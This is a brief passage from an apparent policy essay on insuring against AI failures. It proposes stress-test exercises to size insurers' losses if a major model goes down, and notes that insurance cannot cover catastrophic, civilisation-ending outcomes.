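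Governments could start by finding out how large that loss might be. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends copying a yearly exercise from the American terrorism programme, in which insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. For AI, insurers could count the customers who depend on each major model and estimate the claims if it failed for a day. This would show which insurers couldn't pay those claims, though not how likely a failure is.

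No backstop can compensate people for a catastrophe that destroys the government or kills everyone. Fees and insurance conditions are useful for such risks only if they prevent the loss.
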